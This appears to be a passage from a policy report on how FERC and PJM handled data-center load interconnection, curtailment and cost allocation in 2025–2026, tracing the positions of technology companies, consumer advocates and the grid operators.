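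- clear rules for co-location, which PJM was already addressing in its separate case
- new transmission services for loads that can limit their use of the grid
- faster connections for power plants that serve loads at the same site or nearby

Swett said FERC did not write a national rule because the regions had developed different approaches since October and a rule would take too long. FERC's 2023 rule on connecting power plants began with an advance notice in July 2021, and compliance work was still unfinished in June 2026. The six regions cover nearly two-thirds of the load that pays FERC-regulated rates. Swett encouraged utilities elsewhere to propose their own reforms and said the orders did not rule out a national rule later.

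FERC's decision to issue separate orders was close to what Meta had asked for. Chang noted that FERC had not claimed jurisdiction as broadly as the DOE proposal did. This also addressed some of the concerns that the DCC, NARUC and NASUCA had raised. FERC's findings were still preliminary.

Some of the companies' more specific requests made progress in the PJM order. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The 50-megawatt threshold was higher than Wright's and lower than Meta's. FERC also suggested a limit of 60 to 90 days for studies of all these loads, whether or not they accepted curtailment. Meta had wanted this result, though FERC did not credit it with the idea.

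FERC cited Amazon, Microsoft and other commenters on the need to discourage speculative requests. It suggested a nonrefundable application fee, with financial commitments or other proof of readiness at each stage. It also cited the DCC's complaint that utilities tended to overlook alternatives to traditional grid equipment. FERC's approach would require planners to consider options such as advanced conductors, which can carry more power on existing routes, and to explain any decision not to use them. FERC also wanted to limit disruption to existing agreements and those close to completion, much as the DCC had asked.

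FERC also moved toward Microsoft's position on flexible loads. It proposed extending the new PJM services for co-located data centers to other large loads that could limit their use of the grid. But it wanted new operating requirements for all large loads, including equipment that would let PJM disconnect them remotely when reliability was at risk. Customers would have to pay for that equipment.

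Google got part of what it wanted for paired plants and loads. FERC said planners might need to study only the local effects of a new plant if it agreed to match its output to the hourly demand forecast of a data center no more than two substations away. SPP already had a similar process, which Google had recommended as a national model. The faster study would cover only the plant. The data center would still need its own transmission service, and planners would have to account for any power it would draw from the grid if the plant failed. If the data center was nearby rather than at the same site, FERC expected the plant's special arrangement to end once the plant secured an ordinary connection.

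FERC did not adopt Wright's plan to charge large loads for all their upgrades. Commissioner Lindsay See said the orders supported keeping most upgrade costs in the rates that transmission customers share, so Microsoft might avoid much of the upfront payment it had offered. FERC instead proposed that the customer buying transmission for a data center, usually its utility, guarantee a minimum contribution and provide financial security. This resembled the minimum charges Google had accepted, although the guarantee would not necessarily come from the data center. AES Ohio already had an agreement with Amazon to count the data center's payments toward the utility's transmission costs, so that other customers would pay less.

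Suppose a utility requests service for a 500-megawatt data center that ends up using only 200. At $100,000 per megawatt a year, the utility would pay $20 million instead of $50 million. If its agreement set a minimum of 80 percent, it would pay $40 million. FERC did not choose a percentage and asked for comments on what it should be. The guarantee is most useful when a data center opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens. It may do little about the shortfall that Harvard ELI described, which can last for years even when a data center opens on time and uses all the power it requested.

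Consumer advocates and House Democrats made more progress on transparency than on direct charges. FERC wanted PJM to publish the upgrades needed for large loads, with cost estimates, in a searchable form that state regulators could use when setting retail rates. It also gave PJM 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation for these loads, which the DOE proposal had not expressly addressed.

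The new cases also limited private discussions between the commissioners and interested parties, including state regulators. Chang said this made written filings from every side more important. Technology companies had spent the spring seeking meetings at FERC, but they would now have to make their next arguments mainly on the record.

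## Disputes in 2026 over refusing, curtailing and charging data centers

### Whether PJM can make data centers wait

On November 25, 2025, while FERC was still considering the DOE proposal, PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, filed a complaint against PJM. It asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when there was enough transmission and generating capacity to serve them reliably, and to order PJM to put this rule in its tariff. The New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, adds that the monitor also wanted FERC to find PJM's failure to enforce such a rule unjust and unreasonable.

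The monitor had already proposed a waiting list for large loads during PJM's 2025 talks with its members. The members could not agree on any plan, and PJM's board said it would write its own. The monitor feared that the board's plan would let data centers connect even if the region lacked the capacity, making service less reliable for everyone else.

The DCC and the PJM Power Providers Group, which represents power plant owners, jointly asked FERC to dismiss the complaint on December 5. They said it would slow the pending cases and create uncertainty that would hold back data centers. Utility Dive quotes them calling the need to respond "a distraction and a waste of time". Both groups had commercial reasons to object, since a waiting list would delay the DCC's members and plant owners generally earn more when demand grows faster than supply.

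Some groups without those interests also opposed the complaint. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club agreed that data center growth threatened reliability and affordability, but thought the monitor's request was too vague and would intrude on state authority. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro agreed with much of the monitor's diagnosis but opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to bring new plants online faster and give large loads a reason to accept curtailment.

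Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio supported the monitor, arguing that PJM's review of new connections meant little if PJM could never refuse one. New Jersey's utility regulator said that leaving the matter to the states would not be enough, because a data center in one state can raise costs and reduce reliability in others.

FERC unanimously denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. It found that the monitor had not shown that PJM was breaking any rule, or that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable without a power to refuse large loads. As FERC read them, reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity the region needs and identify shortfalls, but not to fix them, so PJM can still connect customers who make a shortfall worse.

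The denial was more a procedural win for the DCC than an endorsement of its position. FERC said the complaint's defects had nothing to do with "the gravity of the issues", and it expected PJM to file its own plans. In May, the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) still cited the monitor's finding that data center growth was the main reason for tight supply and high prices in PJM's capacity market.

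### PJM's plan to curtail new data centers first

PJM's board chose to connect large loads without waiting for new generation, but to cut their power first in a shortage. PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13, 2026. By then, two capacity auctions in a row had fallen short of PJM's reliability requirement. The more recent one, for the year beginning in June 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short even though prices reached the maximum of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM expected peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for roughly 30 of those gigawatts.

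Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes how the plan would have worked:

1. Utilities would report every load of at least 50 megawatts to a central registry. PJM would record its location, peak demand, planned growth, backup generators and any new generating capacity that came with it.
2. A load that entered service after June 1, 2027 would need enough new capacity to cover its peak demand. Its owner could build that capacity or contract for it, a rule PJM called "bring your own new capacity". The new plants would generally have to offer their capacity in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept whatever price the auction set.
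3. Any demand that remained uncovered would fall under a new Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM could call for cuts to this demand in an emergency, after it had used available generation and cut certain exports and non-firm transmission service.
4. PJM would tell each utility area how much to cut. States and utilities would decide which customers had to comply.

Suppose PJM needed to cut 600 megawatts across three utility areas:

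| Area | New large loads | New capacity they brought | Uncovered demand | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | none | none |
| B | 800 MW | 500 MW | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| C | 900 MW | none | 900 MW | 450 MW |

Area C has three-quarters of the uncovered demand, so it would make three-quarters of the cut. If conditions never became that tight, nobody would have to cut anything. Data centers with backup generators could switch to them and keep running.

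PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would curtail uncovered large loads before even the customers PJM already pays to reduce their use in emergencies. It would black out other customers only as a last resort. PJM would pay large loads for their cuts, at up to half the penalty rate it charges power plants that fail to perform. A data center could waive the payment.

PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for new, uncovered demand, starting with the auction for 2029–2030. This would protect other customers from some of the price increases that data centers cause. It would also make the promise to cut power to data centers first matter much more, because PJM would no longer buy the capacity to serve them in a shortage.

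### The coalition's alternative

The Data Center Coalition (DCC) had given PJM a different plan on June 30, six weeks before PJM went to FERC. In its *DCC Connect & Manage Alternative* (2026), the coalition agreed that new capacity should accompany large new loads but wanted states to decide whether to take part in a curtailment program. Each participating state would create a class of interruptible customers and set the rules for cutting their power. PJM would signal when the grid needed relief, and utilities would make the cuts under the state's rules.

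The coalition argued that PJM would risk intruding on state authority if it required curtailment based on the characteristics of particular retail customers. It also said that states and utilities decide how to treat customers in an emergency, regardless of PJM's tariff. Both points are reasonable, but an opt-in program protects the region only if enough states join. In its summary, the coalition gave no deadline for joining and did not explain what would happen if a state with many data centers stayed out.

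In the meantime, the coalition proposed that utilities offer large commercial and industrial customers "an opportunity to curtail" before cutting off households. This was considerably weaker than PJM's plan, which would have cut uncovered data centers near the start of an emergency. The coalition's measure applied to the final stage, when utilities were about to disconnect customers. It also covered existing factories and other large businesses, so new data centers would not bear the whole burden.

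The DCC addressed this document to PJM, not FERC. It is good evidence of what the DCC wanted while PJM was designing the plan, but it does not establish how the DCC or any of the four companies responded to the version PJM filed.

### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected the interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. The commission said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, Howland reported. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that two small pieces survived. A change to how PJM tracks very large users will go ahead, according to Breslin's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026).

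PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdictional problem by assigning cuts to utility areas and letting states choose which customers to curtail. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, said the plan was designed to avoid conflicts with state authority. But the size of each area's cut depended on which retail customers had brought new generation, and only new large loads would count. The DCC had warned PJM about such a problem in June.

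Similar data centers could also face discrimination. A 500-megawatt data center that opened in May 2027 would keep its ordinary protection from cuts, while an identical one that opened in July without new generation would be among the first to lose power, although both would put the same strain on the grid in an emergency. PJM could reasonably answer that new demand was causing the shortage. The strength of that answer matters because the Federal Power Act prohibits different treatment only if it is undue.

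The decision does not rule out curtailment. Customers who take the contract demand service that FERC ordered in December 2025 choose to limit their use of the grid, and that limit is a term of their transmission service. PJM's rejected plan would have imposed curtailment on customers who had not chosen it.

*FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says FERC's decision leaves the issue largely to the states. That is close to what the DCC wanted, but it also revives New Jersey's objection. If one state protects its data centers from curtailment, customers elsewhere in PJM may face a greater risk of blackouts.

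### Who pays under individual contracts

FERC has also dealt with cost disputes one contract at a time. In November 2025 it approved a transmission security agreement between Amazon and PECO, the Exelon utility that serves the Philadelphia area. Under such an agreement, a large customer generally guarantees payments toward the transmission a utility builds for it, much like the minimum contribution FERC proposed in June 2026. How well this protects other customers depends on the size and length of the guarantee, and a contract with one company does not bind others.

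In August 2026 Microsoft told FERC that agreements for serving its planned data centers in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers, according to Utility Dive (2026). This is an unusual complaint from a customer, but it is consistent with Microsoft's 2025 offer to pay for upgrades upfront. Microsoft would also gain from clearer terms, since it has to operate under the agreements and faces public anger if household bills rise.

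In a separate dispute, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused ComEd, another Exelon utility, of using its monopoly power to block a data center in Illinois. Because a data center usually cannot choose a different utility to connect it to the grid, contracts that protect other customers can also give a utility a way to delay or stop a project it does not want.

FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, instead asked FERC for a general rule requiring data centers to pay the costs of connecting to the transmission system. It made the request on June 5, 2026, two weeks before FERC's show cause orders. Howland (2026), in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection costs*, reported that the company borrowed its approach from the gas pipeline industry.

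FERC generally expects new pipeline customers, and not existing ones, to bear the cost of facilities built for them. For a pipeline expansion, it usually asks whether adding the cost to everyone's rates would raise them. The same test would give different answers for the two upgrades in the report's first example, in which a 200-megawatt data center joins a grid that costs $1 billion a year:

| | Yearly transmission rate per MW if everyone shares the cost | Who would pay under the pipeline test |
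|---|---|---|
| Before the data center connects | $102,041 | — |
| With a $100 million upgrade | $101,200 | Everyone, because the rate falls |
| With a $500 million upgrade | $106,000 | The data center, because the rate would rise |

This test would protect existing customers from a rate increase, but it would not guarantee them the full benefit of sharing the cost of the old grid with a new customer. The rate falls only if the data center opens and uses the power it requested, so a utility would still need a guarantee like the one in a transmission security agreement.

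### The White House pledge

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to serve their data centers, to cover its full cost, and to pay for the grid upgrades the data centers needed. In July the administration expanded the pledge, and public power utilities also signed.

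The pledge goes further than Microsoft's 2025 offer to pay upfront and be repaid later, or Google's offer to accept long contracts and minimum payments, because neither offer necessarily covers the full cost. But FERC cannot enforce the pledge as it would a tariff.

PJM said its curtailment plan was consistent with the pledge. A company that kept its promise to bring new generation would have faced little risk of curtailment, because that generation would have covered its demand. FERC rejected the plan for reasons unrelated to the pledge, but the rejection removed a penalty for companies that did not keep the promise.

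PJM also responded to the shortage by asking FERC on July 31 to approve a one-time "backstop" purchase of new power supplies, with contracts of up to 15 years. The initial target was the latest auction's 6,831-megawatt shortfall, less any new capacity that large loads had already arranged. PJM set a maximum average cost of $555 per megawatt per day. That is about $200,000 per megawatt per year, compared with roughly $120,000 at the auction's price limit. Buying the full target at the maximum would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

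PJM planned to charge the utilities and other companies that supply customers, and let states decide how much of the bill data centers should pay. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, protested that other customers could end up paying for plants built to serve data centers, contrary to the pledge. PJM would answer that only states can set retail rates. That is correct, but if a state did not act, households there could still pay for power plants built to serve a company that had signed the pledge.

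FERC approved only part of the purchase because it was concerned about how PJM would divide the costs. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the process. In October the Energy Department urged better protection for ratepayers in a rare filing at FERC. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that the department said tracking whether projects open, shrink or get cancelled could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. The registry could supply some of that information, but someone would still have to write a rule for assigning the costs.

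### The November 2026 filings

Grid operators answered FERC's June show cause orders on November 16, about three months after the original deadline. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five sets of tariff reforms. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators focused on flexible loads, rules for bringing new capacity, and more transparent costs, according to Howland.

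The DCC and Microsoft had both asked FERC in 2025 to have new loads and power plants studied together. A new plant near a data center may reduce the need for a power line, so studying them separately could lead PJM to plan upgrades for each that neither would need if both were built. A joint study could also help PJM divide the cost of equipment that serves both.

The main drawback is that a data center might have to wait a year for an answer. FERC had suggested studies of 60 to 90 days for large loads, and Google had wanted 90 days for a data center paired with a power plant. For power plants, a one-year review could be an improvement, since PJM's current process takes one to two years.

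Combining the two groups could also make the studies harder to finish. In its latest round, PJM accepted 715 power projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts, and many are unlikely to be built. When a large plant withdraws, engineers may have to recalculate which upgrades the remaining projects need. In a joint study, any plant or data center that dropped out could change the results for both kinds of project. For this reason, the DCC had asked FERC to protect advanced projects from repeated studies.

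On December 1, Miller (2026), the director of transmission policy at CEBA, gave an early response from corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*. Miller called the proposal a "mega queue" and argued that it would slow both new generation and customer connections. CEBA's opposition may indicate how some of the technology companies will respond, but a filing from one of them would be stronger evidence.

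The Maryland Office of People's Counsel and its counterparts in other states had already objected to the June order that led to PJM's filing. They argued in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* (2026) that PJM's existing rules guarantee that households will pay for transmission that data centers need, and that FERC had not required PJM to change those rules. Their objection concerns who pays for the upgrades after PJM has identified them, so a faster or better-organized study would not answer it.

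As of December 5, 2026, the companies and consumer advocates had until December 15 to comment to FERC on the new proposals in the grid operators' responses, according to the timetable from RMI, an energy research group.
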